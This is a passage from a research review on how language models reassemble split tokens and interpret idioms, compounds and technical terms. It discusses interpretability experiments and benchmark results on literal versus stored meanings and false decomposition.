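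Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested this in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) by splitting words that the tokenizer would have left whole. For example, they split "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the model's internal state at "ts" with the entry for each token in its vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, the closest entry was the original word in at least one layer for 93.2% of the split words.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no entry of their own in its vocabulary, so Kaplan and colleagues used another method for them. They copied the model's internal state at the last piece of each word into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 77.4% of the words, the model did so with the state from at least one layer. They conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

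Another experiment tested whether the feed-forward networks were responsible. Removing the few of their updates that matched the whole word cut the recovery rate for words like eat·ing from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect.

Feucht and colleagues found a complementary pattern they call token erasure. They trained simple classifiers to guess nearby tokens from the model's internal state at a given position. At the last token of a word or name, the classifiers quickly became worse at identifying the preceding tokens, and even the token at that position. They suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole, and that it may do the same with idioms such as "break a leg".

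After erasure at the last token, the word's tokens still have their own positions in the text, and attention can go back to them. A model that represents "northeastern" as a whole could therefore still use those tokens when someone asks where the word comes from.

### When reassembly fails

Whether a model recovers a word from its pieces depends on where the word is split, and a split at a morpheme boundary can work worse than one elsewhere. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split "advanced" in two ways and gave each version to Llama 2 7B. The model predicted continuations such as "technology" after ad·vanced, much as it did after the unsplit word. But it predicted "raft" and "iet" after advance·d, which follows the morpheme boundary, apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

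Splitting "poor" into po·or produced a good representation of the word, but splitting "error" into err·or did not, even though both end in the same piece. To locate the mechanism, Busigin and Pinter took such pairs and copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. In the second of the model's 32 layers, this moved the model about halfway towards representing the successful word. In all twelve models they tested, they found that attention sends a weak signal from the earlier pieces and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

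Their results also complicate the idea of an inner lexicon. As the feed-forward network's output was weakened, the match with the whole word declined gradually. If the network looked words up in a list, the word should at some point have disappeared abruptly. Busigin and Pinter take this as evidence that the network computes the word's representation. If so, even retrieving a familiar word from its tokens involves a kind of composition, although the tokens need not mean anything.

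The experiment needed a whole-word token for comparison, so it could not include rare words and technical terms that tokenizers always split. A bad split is most likely to matter for those words, because a model may have nothing better than the pieces to work with when a word is unfamiliar. Kaplan and colleagues never recovered 22.6% of multi-token words, and Hofmann and colleagues found their gains among less frequent words, so there is reason for caution about these cases.

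### Cutting the same text differently

Researchers can test the hypothesis more directly by giving a model the same text split into tokens in different ways. Zheng and colleagues did this on 20 benchmarks, randomly replacing the standard tokens with smaller ones. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, the three models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

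The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the view that tokens determine meaning. They somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because more than half of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, where a model can get some questions right by guessing. OLMo 2's score fell from 85.4% to 48.4% on a set of easy science questions. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness also depends on the language.

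Splitting text differently from the standard tokenizer can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved 36.5% of a set of additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers under its standard tokenizer, which groups digits in threes from the left. It solved 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people do when they write numbers with commas.

The prediction that results change with the cuts is partly right, but these benchmarks are weak evidence about glosses. Most of their questions use familiar words and supply plenty of context, which can make up for one badly cut word. A question like "What does 'superbizarre' mean?" gives the model almost no context. The missing experiment is to cut rare words in two or more ways, ask for definitions, and count how often the wrong definitions use a meaning that only one of the cuts suggests.

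Studies of ordinary errors are less informative. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) gave texts a penalty for split words and compared the penalties of right and wrong answers. With their best measure, wrong answers had significantly higher penalties in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task. That measure rises when a word's pieces are improbable in context, so it may partly reflect how unexpected the word itself is. A plain count of split words gave a significant result in 12 combinations, and for Llama, right answers clearly had higher penalties on two of the seven tasks. Pawar and colleagues call tokenization a "weak cause" of errors.

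### Edits that change only the tokens

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, make the stronger claim that alternative tokenizations mislead models about whether two words are the same. They bracketed 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, models sometimes produced the original word again with different tokens, which the researchers call a phantom edit. For example, a model might replace the single token "unbelievable" with un·bel·ievable. They argue that the model treats the new tokens as a new word. Larger models made phantom edits too.

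In Gemma 3 4B, the only model that Ayoobi and colleagues analysed in this way, about 72% of phantom edits swapped one single token for another, so they didn't involve cuts inside words. The swaps were mostly between two versions of the same word, since tokenizers often have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the word without the space.

Many of these swaps may be failures to follow the instruction rather than confusion about words. A word straight after an opening bracket has no space before it, so a model that copied the word but dropped the bracket could use the other token.

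The researchers also blocked the tokens that had led to phantom edits, and the models then made more real replacements. They conclude that the models could already do the task. But blocking the tokens that spell the old word also makes it harder to repeat that word, whatever caused the repetition. The task also does not involve explaining what words mean, so even if tokens did confuse the models, that would not show that models build false explanations of words from them.

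### Tokenizers that respect morphemes

If splitting words in the wrong places causes misunderstanding, tokenizers that split them better should improve understanding, but the results are mixed. In *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022) addressed the duplicate tokens that spaces create. BERT, for example, uses one token for the "beat" in "beatable" and another for the "beat" in "unbeatable", so nothing in the input connects the two. They made every space a separate token, which raised byte-pair encoding's average score for matching morpheme boundaries from 43.0 to 50.9 out of 100. Models trained with the new tokenizers did better on tasks with complex words but about the same on general language tests.

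Libovický and Helcl (2024), in *Lexically Grounded Subword Segmentation*, ran text through a program that finds likely morphemes before applying the usual tokenization methods. For English byte-pair encoding, this raised the share of cuts that fell on a morpheme boundary from 56.6% to 70.7%. Their tokenizers improved part-of-speech tagging but had little effect on translation.

These results fit the evidence on reassembly. A model that can rebuild most words from arbitrary pieces gains little from better pieces, except when a task depends on unfamiliar words or on word structure. The failure of advance·d is limited evidence against such tokenizers, because Llama 2 had not trained on that split. A model trained from the start with "advance" and "d" as separate tokens might combine them easily.

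It is not always clear how a word should be divided. Stephen and Libovický (2026), in *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features*, note that one reference database divides the German *Wolkenkratzer*, "skyscraper", into *Wolke*, *n*, *kratz* and *er*, while another leaves it whole. The division correctly shows that the word comes from "cloud" and "scratch", but those parts might mislead someone who is trying to work out what the word means.

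A morpheme-aware tokenizer could therefore make some false decompositions more likely. It would correctly split "butterfly" into "butter" and "fly", but those parts are a poor guide to the word's meaning. A tokenizer that isolated "-cillin" might make models even more likely to accept the invented drug "dimicillin". None of these studies asked models to explain words, so none tested this.

### Whole words that still mislead

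Evidence from idioms and invented phrases contradicts the prediction that errors vanish when words stay whole. In ordinary byte-pair encoding, tokens do not cross spaces, and common words usually get one token each. Tokenizers therefore probably leave the words in "You can't golf without a fish" and "Shell sort" mostly intact, so wrong splits are unlikely to have caused the golf-ball explanation or a reading of "Shell" as a reference to layers.

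Single words show a similar pattern. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, redefined common words misled models more often than invented words did, although tokenizers are more likely to split the invented ones. Keeping a familiar word as one token may even make it easier for a model to apply the usual meaning by mistake.

People make these errors without a tokenizer, as they did with "hamburger", and readers automatically split written words into apparent parts. Tokenization probably adds some errors when a word is rare and its pieces resemble the wrong words. But tokenization cannot explain why a model that receives every word intact still combines the words' meanings when it should not.

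## How models choose between stored and composed meanings of idioms

"He kicked the bucket" can mean that he died or that his foot hit a pail. A model that has learned the idiom can produce either reading, but it has to retrieve the first from memory, while it can compose the second from the words. Several groups have examined models' internals to find where each reading arises and what determines which one the model uses. Their work is the most direct evidence of how retrieval and composition compete, although it covers real idioms and mostly measures predicted words and multiple-choice answers.

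### Translation models that were too literal

The problem appeared early in translation, because a translator usually has to choose one reading. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, ran about 37,000 English sentences through models that translate into seven European languages. Each sentence contained one of 1,482 idioms, and its use there was already labelled as figurative or literal. They counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, usually a noun.

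The models translated 76% to 82% of the figurative idioms word for word, depending on the language. Some of these translations may be correct, because some idioms exist in the same form in both languages, but the models clearly tended to compose an idiom's meaning from its words.

In the remaining cases, the models paraphrased. Attention was then stronger among the idiom's words and weaker between the idiom and the rest of the sentence, as if the model were handling the idiom as one unit. Dankers and colleagues next removed from the model's internal states the information that best separated paraphrased idioms from literally translated ones. On average, 27% to 40% of each idiom's paraphrases then became literal, depending on the language. For example, the Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a phrase meaning "we don't agree" to one about seeing no "eye against eye".

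A control experiment suggests that this result reflects fragile paraphrases rather than a switch between the two readings. Removing information about how common the idiom's words were also made 27% to 34% of the paraphrases literal, so different kinds of damage brought back the literal translation.

Newer models still make this mistake. In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to match an idiom with its equivalent in another language, and one of the three wrong options was a word-for-word translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about 65% correct, and a bias towards literal translation was a dominant source of errors. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti et al. (2026) checked 100 of GPT-4.1's translations from Moroccan Arabic and found 43 literal translations but only seven other shifts in meaning.

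### Two scores for one sentence

A translation shows which reading a model used but not how likely the other one was, so Oh and colleagues measured both readings at once, mainly in the small model Llama 3.2 1B. They chose 245 idioms that people had rated as plausible in a literal sense and put each into an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The continuations "old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one.

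To get lists of such words, the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write a figurative paraphrase of each sentence, such as "He would die because he was so", and a literal one, such as "He would kick the container because he was so". They then compared the larger model's next-word predictions after each paraphrase. The 20 tokens that gained most from the figurative paraphrase relative to the literal one became the figurative list, and the 20 at the other extreme became the literal list.

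The figurative score *F* and the literal score *L* of a sentence *s* are sums of the probabilities that the small model gives to the tokens on each list:

*F*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *s*), over the 20 figurative tokens *c*

*L*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *s*), over the 20 literal tokens *c*

If the model gives "old" a probability of 12%, "sick" 8% and the other 18 figurative tokens 10% between them, *F* is 0.30. The two scores need not add up to one, because words on neither list also have some probability.

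Some of the lists don't separate the literal and figurative meanings well. For "They let him off the hook because he was a", the literal paraphrase was about removing him from fishing tackle. Its list includes "fish", but also "criminal" and "thief", which suit the figurative meaning at least as well. Averages over the 245 idioms are therefore more trustworthy than the scores for any single idiom.

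### Knocking out the early layers

A knockout removes what one component contributes while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the score for a reading falls, the component was helping to produce it. Oh and colleagues knocked out the attention or the feed-forward network in one layer at a time. At the idiom's tokens, they replaced the component's output with its average over all the idiom sentences, which carries no information specific to any one idiom.

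Attention had its clearest effect in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). Knocking out attention there lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. The remaining 0.14 must have gone to words on neither list. Knocking out the feed-forward networks in the first three layers also lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. From layer 4 onwards, knockouts at the idiom's tokens changed little, so the model had already retrieved the figurative meaning by then.

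Oh and colleagues suggest that the early layers also suppress the literal reading. The rise in the literal score fits that, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Probabilities add up to one, so when the figurative words lose 0.30, other words must gain it. Words such as "angry" were already likely continuations and could have gained a good share of that even if the early layers had not been suppressing the literal reading.

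To check whether the early layers matter for understanding any sentence, not just idioms, the researchers repeated the knockouts on the two paraphrases, which contain no idiom. Knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 0 damaged both the idioms and the paraphrases, but knocking out the one in layer 1 damaged the idioms much more than the paraphrases.

Activation patching copies a component's activations (the numbers it computes) from one run into another. It can show that the component is enough to produce a result, whereas knockouts show that it is necessary. Mo and colleagues used activation patching on drug names.

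Oh and colleagues first picked the 20 attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) whose removal most reliably favoured the literal reading. They then copied the activations of these heads and of the early feed-forward networks from the "kick the bucket" sentence into the "kick the container" sentence. This made the model continue the container sentence partly as if it were about dying. On average, the figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29, while copying from random components changed either score by less than 0.01.

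The effect varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58, so for some idioms the patch must have had little effect or even the opposite effect.

### Two routes to the next word

The model makes its prediction at the end of the sentence, so information about the idiom has to reach the last token. It can get there directly, when the last token attends to the idiom's words, or through the word after the idiom, "because", which collects that information and passes it on.

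Oh and colleagues separated the routes by patching in activations from the paraphrases. For the route through "because", they replaced the model's state at that word. For the direct route, they replaced the states at the idiom's words and then restored the original state at "because", so that any change had to bypass that word. The table gives the largest average change across layers.

| Route patched | Paraphrase inserted | Figurative score | Literal score |
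|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

They conclude that the route through "because" favours the figurative reading and the direct route favours the literal one. The figures support the claim about the direct route better. Overwriting the direct route with the figurative paraphrase lowered the literal score by 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the route through "because", so much of the literal information seems to travel directly. But overwriting either route with the literal paraphrase lowered the figurative score by 0.10, so this test doesn't show that the figurative reading depends more on "because". Better evidence for that claim is that after layer 4, the model's state at "because" resembled the figurative paraphrase more than the literal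 one.

After a model retrieves an idiom's meaning, the literal reading can still affect which word it predicts next. The main patterns also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, though all are small by current standards.

### What context can and cannot fix

In ordinary text, the surrounding sentences usually show which reading fits. Oh and colleagues put a sentence before each idiom to suggest one reading or the other. "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests literal kicking, while "His breath rattled after every step" suggests death.

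The model began to retrieve the figurative meaning even when the context was literal. Knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 1 still lowered the figurative score by 0.33. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the balance towards the literal reading, since knocking it out raised the figurative score. The model seems to retrieve the idiom's figurative meaning first and correct it afterwards if the context is literal.

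When the context was figurative, knocking out the early feed-forward networks lowered the figurative score by as much as 0.62 and raised the literal score by as much as 0.66. The context still pointed to death, but without the early retrieval step the model favoured words related to kicking a container. Context helped the model select a stored meaning but did not substitute for it.

These figures need some caution because the researchers kept only cases in which the context had moved the model in the expected direction. They also acknowledge that knockouts can push a model into states it would not reach in normal use, so a natural failure of retrieval might have a smaller effect.

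### The same early layers in another model

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) studied eight idioms in Google's Gemma 2 2B by comparing the model's internal states rather than its next-word predictions. For example, it compared the state after "That was a piece of cake" with the state after "That was easy". It also tested near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake", which keep the literal meaning but lose the idiom. By layer 4, the idiom's similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction, while the near-copies stayed below about 0.45.

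Gomes then used path patching, which replaces single connections between components, to find which ones produced this difference. Attention linked the idiom's words mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning formed in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last token, which makes sense, since "a piece of" can be followed by many words other than "cake".

In both studies, models formed the figurative meaning early, and certain attention heads helped with many different idioms. In Gemma, one head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms. Gomes tested whether this head responds to a general signal that marks words as parts of idioms, but found no such signal. When the head processed "bucket", its match with "kicked" scored 72, compared with 50 for "hit", 22 for "faced" and 10 for "missed". The model apparently has to learn a separate link for each idiom, and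 would have none for an invented saying.

Gomes did not track the literal reading to the model's output, so the study does not check the two routes. The suggestion that Gemma keeps both readings open until the context determines which one applies is an untested interpretation of the early processing.

This early joining of words resembles the way models put split words back together. Busigin and Pinter found that this process involves attention in layer 1 too. Patching that attention had about eight times as much effect on split words as on ordinary pairs such as "the cat", which need no joining. They did not test idioms, but the similarity fits Feucht and colleagues' suggestion that models represent some idioms as wholes.

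### Memorized idioms and guessable idioms

These experiments used small models and at most a few hundred English idioms. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) built MIDAS, a larger collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They asked four models to choose each idiom's meaning from five options. The four wrong options were meanings of other idioms. Two resembled the tested idiom's wording, and two resembled its correct meaning. A model had to answer correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time, so blind guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

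GPT-4o answered 91.1% of the English questions correctly but only 71.8% of the Turkish ones. To see how much memory contributed, the researchers removed the last word of each idiom and asked the model to supply it. If it completed "every cloud has a silver" with "lining", they counted the idiom as memorized. They left out idioms whose last word was too easy to guess, then compared equal numbers of memorized and unmemorized idioms.

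| Model | English, memorized | English, unmemorized | Turkish, memorized | Turkish, unmemorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 90.4% | 85.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.7% | 91.0% | 73.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 77.6% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 86.9% | 73.6% | 60.6% | 51.2% |

In all six languages, every model did better on idioms it had memorized. This may be because those idioms are common, rather than because the model remembers their wording. Common idioms are easier to complete, and their meanings probably also appear more often in the training text.

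A model may have stored what an idiom means even if it can't reproduce the exact words, so GPT-4o's 90.4% on unmemorized English idioms isn't necessarily a measure of how well it composes meanings. Aya-Expanse completed more of the English idioms than GPT-4o did, 80% against 67%, yet chose fewer correct meanings. The completion test differed slightly between the two models, but the results still suggest that remembering an idiom's words is a separate ability from remembering its meaning.

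Kim, Shin and colleagues looked for composition more directly by scoring how easily someone could infer each idiom's meaning from its words, on a scale from 1 to 5. The English idioms that GPT-4o answered correctly averaged 2.69, compared with 2.09 for those it got wrong. Correctly answered idioms had the higher average for every model and language. The researchers conclude that models combine memory with composition, and do better when an idiom's words suggest the right meaning.

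However, the models themselves gave these ratings, after seeing the correct meaning. A model that already knew an idiom might have rated the link between its words and meaning as more obvious for that reason, so the ratings may partly reflect knowledge of the idiom rather than how much its parts help.

*Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to substitute a model's ratings for people's. They measured how much each word contributed to an idiom's meaning inside BERT and its successor ModernBERT by hiding one word at a time and checking how far the model's representation moved relative to that of a plain paraphrase. Their best version of this measure correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). This evidence is indirect because they measured internal states and did not ask the models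 for ratings. Human ratings are also an uncertain standard, because people often disagree about which idioms have meaningful parts.

Two further results from MIDAS suggest that context and step-by-step reasoning help more when memory is weak. Adding an example sentence raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2% to 90.7% on a set of Turkish idioms, but only from 91.5% to 95.2% on an English set. Asking Qwen2.5-32B to think step by step helped in Korean and Turkish, its two weakest languages, but hurt in the other four. One possible reason is that working through the words can lead a model away from a meaning it had already stored. QwQ-32B, a related model trained to reason, did better in every language when it reasoned first, so reasoning does not hurt every model.

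### When retrieval fails

Recent models can also make the opposite mistake of applying the stored meaning where the literal one fits. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on idioms in context, with both the figurative and the literal meaning among four options. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 was right on 97.0% of the figurative uses but only 35.2% of the literal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6% and 40.2%.

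Some of the literal options did not quite match the sentence, especially in Japanese, which may have lowered these scores. But native speakers scored 99% on a sample of the Russian questions, against 65% for the better of the two proprietary models, so imperfect options can't fully explain the low scores.

The researchers also asked the models "What does the phrase mean?" with no context and only the literal and figurative readings to choose from. Gemini favored the figurative reading by 79 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 55. So when a model has learned an idiom well, it defaults to the stored meaning. Mixtral, an older open model, had almost no preference and was the most accurate on literal uses.

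GPT-5.2's accuracy on figurative uses fell to 86.7% in twelve languages and dialects with less text available for training, including Yoruba, Tamil and Moroccan Arabic, while its accuracy on literal uses rose to 58.9%. This would be expected if the two readings compete, because a weaker memory of the idiom makes the literal reading more likely to win. However, the idioms differed between languages, so the comparison can't show that weaker memory caused the change.

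Together with the knockouts, these results suggest how a model could come to explain a real idiom wrongly. If the model fails to retrieve the stored meaning, the literal reading is still available, so it may build a definition from "kick" and "bucket", much as it would for an invented term. The same would apply to an idiom the model had never learned.

This is an inference, because the experiments measured next-word predictions, translations and multiple-choice answers, not written explanations. Almheiri and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions cannot fully capture open-ended interpretation.

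None of these experiments followed the further step from a literal reading to a false gloss. A model that had lost the meaning of "kick the bucket" would probably treat the scene as a metaphor, perhaps for giving up in frustration, much as Google's summary explained a fish as a golf ball. It would be less likely to define the idiom as "to strike a pail with the foot", since people rarely ask about a phrase that means just what its words say. Researchers could test this by disabling the early retrieval components while a model writes a definition, then checking whether the definition starts to draw on kicking and buckets.

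## Guessing the meaning of compounds and technical terms from their parts

Compounds are more tempting to explain from their parts than idioms, whose words often have little to do with their meaning. A bookshelf, for example, is a shelf that holds books. But the reader also has to work out how the parts are related. A snowman is made of snow, while a milkman delivers milk. The title of a 2018 paper by Vered Shwartz and Chris Waterson gives another example: olive oil is made of olives, but baby oil is made for babies.

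The names of sorting algorithms vary in the same way. "Merge sort" is named after something the method does, "heap sort" after a data structure it uses, "bubble sort" after the way items move like rising bubbles, and "Shell sort" after a person. Anyone guessing the meaning of "lantern sort" from its parts has to choose one of these relations first. The guess can therefore be wrong even if both words are understood correctly, as it would be if a model explained "baby oil" as oil made from babies.

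### Choosing the relation

Linguists have tried to list the possible relations between the words in a compound. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) describes lists that range from eight prepositions, such as "of" and "from", to dozens of finer categories. Many compounds fit several categories at once. A business zone, for example, both contains businesses and exists for business.

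*Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy* (Shen and Baayen, 2026) cites an experiment in which people matched 600 English compounds with 16 possible relations. Participants agreed unanimously on a relation for only two compounds, and the median compound drew more than five relations. So even familiar words often have no single correct relation against which to mark a model's answer.

People do prefer some interpretations of a compound to others, though. They are more likely to take "cactus fish" to mean a spiky fish than a green one, because spikes are more typical of cacti than greenness is. The interpretation also depends on the kind of thing the compound names. The first word tends to indicate how people make or use a man-made object, such as a "stew skillet", but an essential property of a natural kind, such as where a "swamp squash" grows.

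In most English compounds, the second noun, called the head, names the kind of thing the compound refers to. For example, a soup spoon is a kind of spoon. But a ladyfinger is a small cake, so a reader who relies on the head will sometimes get even the basic category wrong.

### GPT-3 and the chocolate crocodile

Two early studies tested how GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020, interpreted new compounds. Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, gave it 38 compounds, including "stew skillet", that other researchers had already asked people to explain. They labelled the relation between the two nouns in each of GPT-3's answers. At the best setting, the frequency of each relation in the model's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with its frequency in people's answers.

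Li and colleagues replaced the familiar words with random letters to test whether GPT-3 had learned the general difference between man-made objects and natural kinds, or only what stews and skillets are like. One prompt contained explanations of "strawberry", "cookie" and "strawberry cookie", followed by definitions of a "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and a "putrlv" as a piece of furniture. GPT-3's task was to explain what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" was.

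The correlation with people's answers fell to 0.105. The researchers discarded about a third of the answers even at the setting that produced the fewest unusable ones. Roughly 30% of the discarded answers reversed the compound, for example by describing a kind of fruit instead of a kind of furniture.

GPT-3 clearly relied on familiar words. But the people it was compared with explained compounds of ordinary words, and they might also have struggled with "gmtomflxri putrlv". So the result is weak evidence that people use general principles and that GPT-3 did not.

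Coil and Shwartz tested GPT-3 on 110 familiar compounds and 105 that were rare or absent in a large body of web text. Human judges accepted 95.6% of its explanations of the familiar compounds and 83.8% of its explanations of the unfamiliar ones. They accepted 73.3% of crowd workers' explanations of the unfamiliar compounds. The workers' pay rewarded speed, and the judges rejected some reasonable human answers, so careful people would probably have scored higher.

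In one failure, GPT-3 defined a chocolate crocodile as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa". It apparently retrieved a description of crocodiles and ignored the word "chocolate". Mo and colleagues later found that models made a similar error with invented drug names, attributing the properties of a real medicine to a fictitious one.

Coil and Shwartz also checked how many short word sequences in the answers appeared in the web text. For existing compounds, sequences from correct explanations appeared more often than those from incorrect ones. The pattern reversed for rare compounds, so reusing stored text seems to have helped with existing compounds but hurt with rare ones.

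These scores are weak evidence about false decomposition, because the researchers kept only rare compounds for which they could think of a sensible meaning. Combining the meanings of the parts was the right strategy for nearly every item, so a model that always did this could score well and still misinterpret "Shell sort".

### Adding the parts together

Other researchers have studied composition with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meanings. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested whether they could predict a compound's embedding from those of its two parts. Their simplest method was to add them:

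*ŵ* = *u* + *v*

Here *u* and *v* are the embeddings of the two parts, and *ŵ* is the predicted embedding of the compound. The researchers compared *ŵ* with the compound's actual embedding using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

They used LADEC, a database of 8,956 English compounds with human ratings of transparency. Simple addition gave an average similarity of 0.85 for embedding models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI. BERT scored 0.89, but this means little because its embeddings of unrelated compounds were also very similar to each other.

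For the three newer models, the predictions had a weak tendency to be closer for compounds that people rated as predictable from their parts, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.28. For BERT, the correlation was slightly negative. Addition therefore captures only some of what people mean by transparency.

Nagar and colleagues then made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut", by recombining parts from LADEC. With Mistral's embeddings, addition predicted these about as well as the real compounds (0.86 against 0.85). They conclude that the models' ability to compose comes from their architecture, not their training data. That doesn't follow, because all the models had been trained, and training on real compounds could have taught them to combine other words. Comparing trained and untrained versions of the same network would be a better test.

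As expected, the embedding of "zoodough" resembles "zoo" plus "dough", since the model has little other information about the word. But real compounds were on average almost as close to the sum of their parts as invented ones were, even though LADEC includes words such as "hotdog" and "hamstring", whose meanings are hard to guess from their parts. The parts seem to remain prominent even when the model could have learned the whole word. Some of this similarity may come from shared spelling, because "hotdog" contains the same letters as "hot" and "dog".

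A high similarity score also doesn't mean the prediction identifies the right meaning. In *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity*, Baayen, Berg and Mohamed (2025) held back 815 of 8,147 English compounds for a stricter test. Adding the parts' embeddings picked out the right compound 18.0% of the time, and a rule they fitted to the other compounds raised this to 23.8%. The embeddings differed from those Nagar and colleagues used, but together the results suggest that the parts often reveal a compound's general topic without revealing its exact meaning.

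In research cited by Baayen and colleagues, native speakers also had great difficulty guessing what new compounds such as "acid cap" meant, even when they saw some of the original context.

### Analogy with known compounds

Shen and Baayen argue that people interpret a compound by analogy with others that share one of its parts. They modeled this process for Mandarin, in which most words are compounds. If they are right, a single rule for all compounds may be the wrong approach.

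Take 书店, "bookshop", which consists of 书, "book", and 店, "shop". The analogy model looks at other compounds that begin with "book", such as 书架, "bookshelf", whose second part means "frame". Subtracting the embedding of "frame" from that of "bookshelf" shows what "book" contributed. The average of these differences over all known compounds that begin with "book" is *d*₁. The model calculates *d*₂ in the same way from compounds that end in "shop". Its prediction for the new compound is

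*ŵ* = ½ [(*v* + *d*₁) + (*u* + *d*₂)].

The model starts with "shop" and adds what "book" usually contributes, then starts with "book" and adds what "shop" usually contributes, and averages the two results.

Shen and Baayen compared this analogy model with one that applies a single learned rule to every compound, using 42,126 Mandarin words. When they held back a random tenth of the words, the analogy model identified 17% of them and the single-rule model 16%. The analogy model did much better on words both models had already seen, but partly because its averages for a known compound include the compound itself. If the compound's parts occur in no other compound, the formula returns the right answer.

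The single rule did better on new three-character words, 53% to 47%, but the analogy model was modestly better at predicting how quickly people recognised two-character words. In the body of the paper, Shen and Baayen describe analogy as a serious competitor to a single rule. The evidence supports that description, but the title makes a stronger claim.

*Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences? (2025)* examines questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. Analogy with known phrases often gave the same answers as people, but not always, and the best language model did better than the analogy model on new phrases. This suggests that language models can do more than copy from similar phrases when they combine an adjective and a noun.

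Neither study asked language models to write glosses, but models could plausibly produce false decompositions by analogy. In "merge sort", "heap sort", "bubble sort" and "insertion sort", the first word describes the method. A model that generalised from these names would explain "Shell" in "Shell sort" as a description of the method too. For a syndrome, it would instead explain an unfamiliar first word as a surname, because so many syndromes are named after people. If this is right, a model's mistakes about an unfamiliar term should depend on how people named similar things. Researchers could test this by putting the same invented word before "sort" and "syndrome".

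### Is reading meaning from parts a shortcut?

A shortcut is a rule that works on most training cases but fails when its cue points to the wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues grouped many examples under the name "shortcut learning" in 2020. A model that has to decide whether one sentence implies another may learn that sentences with the same words usually imply each other, and then wrongly conclude from "The doctor paid the actor" that the actor paid the doctor.

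Coil and Shwartz note that the meanings of most noun compounds can be derived from their nouns, so training would reward a language model for guessing a term's meaning from its parts. This fails for terms such as "ladyfinger" and "Shell sort", whose meanings can't be derived from their parts. The problem would also be hard to see in ordinary tests if they contained few such terms.

The cue in a typical shortcut has little to do with the right answer, but people usually choose a compound's parts for their meaning, so a model that ignored the parts would be worse at understanding language. A model might rely on the parts only when it has no better information, or it might also use them in place of a meaning it has stored. Only the second would be a shortcut in the full sense, because the model would be using the easy cue when it had a better one.

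A simple calculation shows how composing could look reliable and still fail often on rare terms. Suppose that a share *p* of terms is transparent and that the model has stored the meanings of a share *r* of the opaque ones. If it composes a meaning whenever it has none stored, its error rate is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of both common and rare terms are transparent. A model that has stored 95% of the common opaque terms but only 30% of the rare ones would misdefine 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of common terms and 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of rare terms. In a test where 95% of the terms were common, its overall error rate would be only about 1.7%, so its weakness on rare terms would be easy to miss.

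The calculation assumes that every term is either transparent or opaque, and that composing a meaning from the parts always works for transparent terms and never for opaque ones. It also assumes that the model uses a stored meaning whenever it has one, that stored meanings are correct, that the model never declines to answer, and that rare terms are as likely to be transparent as common ones. The table shows what happens when two of these assumptions change.

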